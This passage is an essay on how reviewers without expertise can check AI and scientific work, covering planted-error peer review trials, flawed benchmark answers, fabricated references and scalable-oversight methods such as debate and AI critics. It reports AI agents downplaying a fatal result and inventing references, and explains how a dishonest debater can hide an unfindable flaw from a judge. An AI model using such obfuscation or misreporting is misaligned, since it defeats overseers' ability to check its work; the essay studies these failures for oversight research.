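A scientific claim usually depends on events outside the paper, such as how a hospital decided which patients got a new drug. The proof checker Lean cannot verify those events, and neither can a referee who sees only the paper. The referee has to judge whether the paper's account is coherent. Since the 1990s, researchers have planted errors in papers to test how well medical referees do this.

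### Eight weaknesses, then nine errors

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. They wanted to know whether referees do better if they have to sign their reports or don't know who wrote the paper. The five groups they compared, which are listed in the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, hardly differed. On average, the 221 referees who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

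In a later trial, published in full in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. They invited 607 referees, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and *Keep calm and carry on* says that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each report. On average, the referees found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. The error they noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which is among the first things to look for in a trial. Yet fewer than 40% of the referees who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

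Some referees had training between the first and second papers, either at a workshop or from a package they studied at home. They found about three major errors in the second paper, while the untrained referees found 2.1. The advantage had gone by the third paper, six months later, which suggests that the training mostly reminded people what to look for.

Other attempts to train referees have done no better. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites several schemes that had little impact, and evidence that referees get worse with time. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, followed 306 experienced referees over four years while editors rated 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the background factors studied, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings.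 *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did predict editors' ratings. But these ratings don't directly measure how many errors a referee catches, since an editor may also like a review for being clear or polite.

Referees can miss two thirds of the errors in a paper and still recommend rejecting it. Even among the untrained referees, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper in Schroter's trial. However, every paper in the trial contained planted errors, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with that figure, and the BMJ rejects most submissions anyway.

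Referees are also less likely to catch a problem in a paper with fewer errors. A referee who finds, on average, 2.6 errors out of nine has about a 29% chance of finding any given error, including the only error in a paper. If those chances are independent, the same referee has a 95% chance of finding at least one of nine errors, and three such referees would together have a 64% chance of finding a lone error. A paper by a good AI system is more likely to resemble the paper with one error than the paper with nine.

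Referees are worst at noticing what is missing. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's experiment also had trouble noticing what an AI system had left out of its analyses.

### Five minutes to check an answer

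Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. Specialists wrote the questions, each with an answer and a rationale, and other specialists reviewed them. But reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is often only enough for a plausibility check on a research-level question.

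In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found published evidence that directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers. According to one official answer, a single-dose ampoule remains usable for one hour after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The auditors and an independent expert read the US standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials and requiring an ampoule's contents to be used immediately. A reviewer who half remembered a one-hour rule would have seen nothing odd in the official answer.

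The organisers responded with their own checks and reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's method. The counting rule therefore probably explains much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Neither side measured an exact error rate, because experts and published papers sometimes disagree with correct answers.

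The organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which would have concentrated the errors, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have false answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and about 50 with false answers, so the share with false answers rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers who check the remaining questions therefore need to be much better than they would need to be without the filter.

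In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam with help from experts and AI models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the revisions corrected notation or the rationale without changing the answer.

One of the false answers concerned speculative decoding, a method in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of proposals the target would accept if the same model played both parts. The correct answer is all of them, because the method accepts each proposal with a probability of 1 or the target's probability divided by the draft's, whichever is smaller, and for identical models that ratio is 1. The official answer was slightly less than all of them, on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers differently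 in the two roles. A reviewer could easily mistake this detail about chips for practical expertise.

Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions with a corrected problem or answer. Part of that gain may be circular, because AI models had helped find the faults and propose the corrections.

### Half an hour with the web

GPQA, a 2023 test, measured how well skilled people answer questions outside their own field when they have plenty of time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the design, which uses 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web freely and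 spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would average 25%.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test was released, already higher than the non-experts. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts on the Diamond subset, which contains 198 of the hardest questions, and by the end of 2025 the best models scored more than 90% on it. Experts and non-experts reviewing these models' answers would now be checking work on questions that the models answer more accurately than they do.

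The participants answered questions rather than reviewing answers, but their scores give a rough idea of how they would do as reviewers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 such questions right. As in the calculation for Kelly and colleagues' exam, the reviewer makes independent mistakes and rejects every answer that differs from their own. Here, those mistakes are also spread equally across the three wrong options.

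| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsider (34% right) | 594 of 900 | 78 of 100 | 6.7% |
| Expert (65% right) | 315 of 900 | 88 of 100 | 2.0% |
| Nobody | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 10.0% |

The outsider catches 78% of the wrong answers but also rejects 66% of the correct ones, so more than 500 hours of work reduces the share of errors among the accepted answers by only a third. The expert does much better but still rejects more than three correct answers for every wrong one. Real reviewers would also see the model's reasoning, which could help them find an error or persuade them that there wasn't one.

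### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Sometimes even experts cannot check a claim because the evidence doesn't exist yet. For example, someone who proposes an experiment implicitly claims that it will turn out to be worth doing. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to rate research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The experts judged the AI system's ideas more novel than those of human researchers.

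Si et al. (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, between ideation and execution.

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
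|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas at first scored higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, but ended up scoring lower, 4.13 to 4.78. The final gap could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that they were worse.

These reviewers worked in the right field, and on three of the four measures their first impressions of the human ideas held up almost exactly. The only ideas they misjudged badly were the AI ones. One possible reason is that the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ran a tournament to pick the most promising. Selecting the best-looking few from thousands favours ideas that look better than they are, which is another case of regression to the mean. A human researcher who proposes one idea has done much less of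 this selection.

The system dates from 2024, and a current one might well produce ideas that hold up when carried out. The experts could not have known whether the ideas they read would hold up until someone tried them.

### References that nobody looked up

Catching an invented reference takes no expertise, because anyone can search for the title online and see that the paper doesn't exist. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Their software checked 97.1 million references against bibliographic databases and found that 4,046 of them, across 2,810 papers, matched no known publication, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

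Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The audit could not determine the cause. Language models are a likely cause, but companies that sell fraudulent papers also invent references.

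The true numbers are probably higher. Practical Neurology notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which a fictional paper would normally lack. The researchers estimated that 91% of the flagged references were really invented, but they did not estimate how many invented ones the software missed. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references, including those in preprints from many other fields, and put the number of invented ones at 146,932 in 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits, which covered about the same number of papers. Because the audits searched different material in different ways, the gap between their totals is weak evidence of how much worse the problem is outside medicine.

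Invented references look like real ones. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that auditors could check did not exist. The invented references were about the paper's narrow topic, had recent dates and named real urologists as authors. Yin found that invented references tend to credit scholars who are already prominent, which presumably makes them look even more convincing.

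A few invented references are absurd. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in four of 50 survey papers about AI, including one whose author was named as "The AI Guy". Whoever prepared the survey that cited it cannot have read the reference list carefully.

Referees could catch nearly all of this but have little reason to try. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 checkable references each. At the rate for early 2026, a referee would have to look up around 10,800 references to find one affected paper. At two minutes each, that would take 360 hours. Software can do the same lookups with little human effort, and Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers run it before peer review.

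Topaz became interested in the problem after a journal queried a reference in one of his own manuscripts. An AI tool he was using to polish the text had silently inserted it, Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. So some journals catch invented references before publication, and the audit could not count these because it covered only published papers. Corrections seem to be slow after publication. At the time of the audit, publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, though a correction might be enough for a paper with a single invented reference.

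Automatic checks can fail too. Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals, told the reporter 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that existing tools cannot always identify realistic AI-generated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* extracted no references from 16 of its 50 papers. Three of the four papers with invented references were among those 16, so anyone who treated "no problems found" as a pass would have cleared them.

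In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If they do become rarer, the cause is more likely to be better models and automatic lookups than more observant referees.

### Where judgement did help

People without expertise can sometimes tell a weak finding from a strong one. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues published an experiment in 2020 in which 233 people without a PhD in psychology read short descriptions of 27 well-known social science findings and predicted which ones had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

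Even 67% is far from reliable, but it is better than chance, and these people had no training in the field. They did have a lifetime's experience of how people behave, which most of the findings were about. One well-known finding that failed to replicate was that looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* makes people less religious. Most adults have beliefs that this contradicts, but none about whether an ampoule remains usable for an hour, so the 67% figure gives little reason to expect laypeople to do as well in chemistry. A reviewer of social science who relies on first impressions will also tend to reject true findings that are surprising.

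*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment that gave people with the relevant skill a formal role in approving AI agents' research. The agents carried out complete social science studies using four large datasets, three on health and ageing and one from Qing dynasty population registers. In 100 runs, they worked without human approval. In another 100, with the same underlying model, a human researcher had to approve the research question, then the strategy for showing cause and effect, and finally publication. These runs also used fixed code instead of AI-written code to prepare the data and compute the estimates.

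Three experts who did not know which runs were supervised found critical failures in 72 unsupervised runs and 16 supervised ones. The difference was greatest for the Qing registers, where the failure rate was 88% without supervision and 16% with it. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 unsupervised runs and three supervised ones.

The human decisions account for only part of this. In 80 further runs, Zhu and colleagues switched the approvals and the fixed code on and off separately.

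| | With human approvals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 runs failed | 7 of 20 |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With human approvals, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The fixed code made a bigger difference, with 11 failures when it was used and 23 when it wasn't.

The scoring also favours the researcher's approval checks, because a run counted as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed study. A researcher who refused everything would have had no failures. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures. Presumably the researcher had stopped at least 19 of the 35, which would be a catch rate of 54% or more for that kind of flaw. Zhu and colleagues do not report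 how many sound studies the researcher refused, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

In one study, the agents compared rural people with urban people to find out whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and the fixed code showed that they were not. In early drafts, the agents reported this result but played it down and suggested ways around it. A reader who did not know why the earlier trends mattered could have accepted those suggestions, but the researcher knew the problem was fatal and refused to approve the study.

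## Do web searches, AI critics or debates supply the missing skill?

A reviewer who cannot judge an answer can search the web, question the system that wrote it, or ask another AI system to criticise it. Each of these produces more claims, which the reviewer may be no better able to judge.

Philosophers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, as a juror must when expert witnesses disagree. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice could use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the experts' credentials, interests that might bias them, and their track records.

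### Choosing between two AI experts

A novice who cannot assess an argument can still notice how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. With two AI systems, even rebuttals are little evidence of which one knows more, since a language model can always produce something that sounds like a rebuttal.

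Credentials depend on other experts' judgement that someone deserved a degree or a job. The nearest thing an AI system has is a test score, which depends on people having written the right answers, and Humanity's Last Exam has some wrong answers in its answer key.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easy for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But such evidence helps only if the two experts have different interests. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases, so two such agents may lean towards the same wrong answer.

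Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people cannot say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't. A track record is much easier to collect for an AI system than for an expert witness, because anyone can give the system thousands of questions with known answers. However, the record covers only questions whose answers eventually become known, and if two systems with equally good records disagree, their records do not show which is right this time.

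The remaining option is to check whether other experts agree, but a second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

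Suppose two AI systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer rejects the first system's answer whenever the second disagrees.

| Share of the first system's mistakes that the second repeats | Answers that are right when both agree | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 98.8% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 93.5% | 40% | 4.4% |
| 100% (copies) | 90% | 0% | 0% |

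The two systems are equally accurate in every row, so the reviewer cannot tell from their accuracy which row applies. To find out, someone has to compare their mistakes on questions with known answers. Most of the models failed the same version of Kelly and colleagues' spatial puzzles, so a second opinion would often not have helped.

### Did questioning the model help?

A novice can also question an AI system for as long as they like. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with a model that is now obsolete. They used a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed and named sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and researchers then compare those answers with the experts'.

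One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialised knowledge. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Separate sets of 100 questions measured how well people did without the model.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
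| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together clearly did better than either alone. But each group had only five people, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each because that person did too well without the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a reviewer of new work never does. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model, somewhat more than their accuracy justified. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

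Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that people who asked more did worse on the exam questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

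A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain, even if nobody judged whether any of the model's answers was correct. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They will be right about 57% of the time, which matches their actual score. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will be right about 75.5% of the time, close to the observed 75.4%.

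With a better model, one that was right 95% of the time, what these people know would add about two percentage points instead of 18. It would add nothing if the model already correctly answered every question they know the answer to.

This evidence is only suggestive. People probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also fits the story questions less well. The same calculation predicts 72% for them, below the observed 76.8%, and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. One participant described asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then checking it against the story. A quotation is close to a certificate, because anyone who can read can confirm that it is in the text.

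### Reading both sides, then searching the web

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on which participants were unlikely to have any knowledge that the AI lacked. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct, and chose the questions so that it answered 75% of them correctly.

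In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed each one with an older OpenAI model and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

The model answered one of each participant's four questions wrong, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 18%. When 75% of the model's answers are correct, checking them beats accepting them all only if the catch rate is more than three times the false alarm rate, and here it was about twice the false alarm rate.

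Even some of the 72 successes were luck. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. They would find no contradictions in a system that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but a test found no reliable effect of the arguments on overall accuracy. However, these participants were less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and they did clearly better on the questions it had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, reading the case for the other answer is an easy way to catch more errors.

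In the second experiment, people had far more time and could use the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers in the UK read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They could not use other AI systems. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. One Lojban question asked for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, and GPT-4's list included looking up both words.

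| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its list of points and web research | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

The 106 participants did about 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted everything. In the first wave, participants with GPT-4's list did slightly worse than those without it. Legal and medical experts and a Lojban specialist thought only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to help.

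Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened among the later participants too, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of the claims behind a conclusion made people more confident in the conclusion itself.

Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true, and a reviewer checks three at random. There is a 70% chance that all three are true. If 75% of answers are right, and right answers rest only on true claims, finding three true claims should raise the reviewer's confidence from 75% to about 81%. In the other 30% of cases, the reviewer finds the false claim, and confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, so people must have given too much weight to the support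 they found or missed the evidence against the answer.

Two of the ten people who had only the web scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. People can evidently score very well by researching without an AI answer, but ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer lowered scores.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves, because training gives the experts a large advantage. The freelancers' results fit that view, but web research can still help novices check some claims. For example, anyone can use it to discover that a reference doesn't exist.

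Software did no better with these questions. Recchia and colleagues had one model break answers into separate facts, checked each fact with automatic web searches, and then asked the model for a verdict. This did not beat asking a model directly, and neither did fine-tuning another model on records of how the two best researchers had worked.

### A critic that says where to look

GPT-4's list showed people which points to check, but not what was wrong with them. A better critic describes a specific error, such as "This function returns 3 when the input is 7, but it should return 4." The reviewer then has to confirm an error rather than find one. A reviewer who knows what the function should do can run it with that input, without having to think of the test.

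In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. To give it known errors to learn from, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

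Invented flaws do more harm when the reviewer can't test the critic's reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs contain an error, and a critic reports real flaws in 40 of them and invented flaws in 190 of the correct ones. A reviewer who can test each report will confirm the 40 real flaws and dismiss the 190 invented ones. A reviewer who can't test them knows only that about one report in six is real, and can either reject all 230 programs or ignore the critic.

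AI critics also miss errors. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha et al., in which language models often failed to refute subtly incorrect programs even when they could write correct ones from scratch. Those models are older, and a stronger critic presumably misses fewer errors. But Zhou and Xu found that stronger models' mistakes are also harder for AI judges to catch, so a critic may have to improve just to catch the same share of them.

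### Why debate might favour the truth

If the system that wrote the answer can reply to the critic, the exchange becomes a debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate over a large change to a program could work. The critic says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation to show the value is right, and the critic replies that one step relies on a library that does not behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, but the critic claims the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to find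 out which version is installed.

Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater claims that an argument of 1,024 steps is correct, and the other knows that step 700 is false. The second debater says the mistake is in the second half of the argument, then in the first half of that half, and keeps halving the range. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to examine.

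In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one.

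These judges lacked access to a text, which is different from lacking skill. A judge who has not read a story will understand a relevant sentence as soon as a debater quotes it, but a judge who has not studied surgery may read every sentence a debater quotes from a textbook and still not know who is right.

The single adviser was also a weak baseline, since accepting everything it said would give an accuracy of 50%. A real AI system argues for the answer it favours and is usually right. Kenton et al. (2024) tested this situation with weaker language models as judges, and debate was not consistently better overall than hearing the system argue for its own answer. The judges did better with debate when the system was wrong and worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues' participants also did better on the model's wrong answers when they had seen both sides. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues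 knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than seeing a modern frontier model's answer and reasoning.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. They had found and fixed several ways to win dishonestly, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*, they had no fix for this problem and thought it might be an important limitation of debate.

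Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to explain the problem. A small example is 8,051, which is 83 × 97. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so the number is not prime, though this test doesn't reveal its factors. A computer can run similar tests on numbers far too large to factor.

With a number that large, the debate could go like this:

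1. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime.
2. To support this, they divide all the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor.
3. The honest debater has run the test and knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which, so they have to guess.
4. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each, and so on.
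5. The debate ends with a single possible factor. It almost certainly does not divide the number, so the judge sees a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater does not know where the flaw is either, so no one can catch them in a deliberate lie about one of the ranges. In this example the honest debater could show the judge the test, but often a person who knows that an argument is wrong has no such proof. Abouzaid knew that the AI proof of the eighth First Proof question had a gap before he found it, and at that point a judge without his knowledge would have had to take his word for it.

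Researchers can avoid the problem by requiring the whole argument in advance, in pieces small enough for a person to judge. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out a version of debate that does this. But for a program, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would use up most of the time debate was supposed to save.

### Letting the critic say "somewhere in here"

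In prover–estimator debate, one system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, acts as the critic by estimating how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

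Suppose exactly one of the prover's ten ranges contains a factor and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing none, but also says that exactly one contains a factor, which implies that the number is not prime. The prover picks a range, which is probably free of factors, and correctly says that 90% is too low. But the estimate was off by only ten percentage points, so the prover earns little. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the next estimate is off by only about one point.

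The amounts at stake grow with each round. A dishonest estimator may gain a little early on, but it must eventually contradict its earlier estimates or face the final human judgement. An honest prover can then win back more than it has lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these rules reward correct answers under certain assumptions. The prover must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is small.

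One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof whose conclusion depends on all of its 100 steps is far less stable. If one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof is certainly invalid, so ρ is 100.

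The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is roughly 64 debates for the drug studies and a million for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

If an argument isn't stable, the prover loses even when the conclusion is true. The protocol therefore protects the reviewer from hidden flaws, but it also rejects some correct work, possibly a lot. This tradeoff is sensible when accepting a wrong answer would be much worse than rejecting a right one.

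The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it does not promise the right verdict on each one. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but its method for constructing one needs information that would take exponential computing power to obtain. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. The upper bound on the estimator's work also grows with the number of claims per round, by a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

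An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how well people or language models would do under these rules.

### As the gap grows

A useful method has to keep working when the system being checked keeps improving and the judge does not. In debates about reading comprehension and factual questions, Engels et al. (2025) found that stronger AI judges reached the right verdict more often, while stronger debaters did not affect the judges' accuracy. This suggests that a judge can cope with a more capable system, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult. The stronger judges may have known more of the answers, as Bowman's participants may have. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters improve.

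Fuzzy tasks are also a problem, because breaking a question down helps only if a person can judge the smaller questions more reliably than the original. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how strongly an experiment on one AI model is evidence about whether another is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Two debaters could narrow a large safety claim down to that question, and experts might still disagree about the answer.

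Debate can also fail when both debaters make the same mistake. If both accepted a false claim like the one behind some of the AI answers to Martin Hairer's question in First Proof, the debater arguing for the right answer might never challenge it. Two copies of one model are cheap to run and closely matched, but they are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

A debate can reach the right verdict on every study and still leave the reviewer with a false picture of the evidence as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings, which may depend on the same assumptions.

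A reviewer cannot always detect this dependence by comparing the findings two at a time. Suppose three studies are each wrong half of the time, and the number of wrong studies is always one or three. Any two of them will look independent, because both are wrong a quarter of the time, just as independent studies would be. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as if they were independent.

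## What can a reviewer without the expertise still check?

Some checks take less skill than doing the task and don't depend on a critic or debater being honest. The table lists five.

| Check | What failing shows | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do answers that must agree really agree? | At least one is wrong, but not which | They may all be wrong together |
| Are the units, limits and conserved quantities right? | The answer is wrong | Many wrong answers have the right form |
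| Does the system solve problems with known answers? | It makes mistakes on problems of this kind | This answer may be one of its mistakes |
| Do the cited sources exist? | The reference is false, though the claim may be true | The source may not support the claim |
| Does the output answer the reviewer's question? | It is no use for this purpose, even if correct | It may be wrong |

### Answers that must agree

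If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used rules like this to find mistakes in chess, forecasting and law without knowing the right answers.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Only pawn moves and castling depend on direction, so rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no possibility of castling should not change its value. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), its rating changed by more than 0.5 when the board was rotated or mirrored. A beginner can see that at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves made these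 failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer, but a program designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

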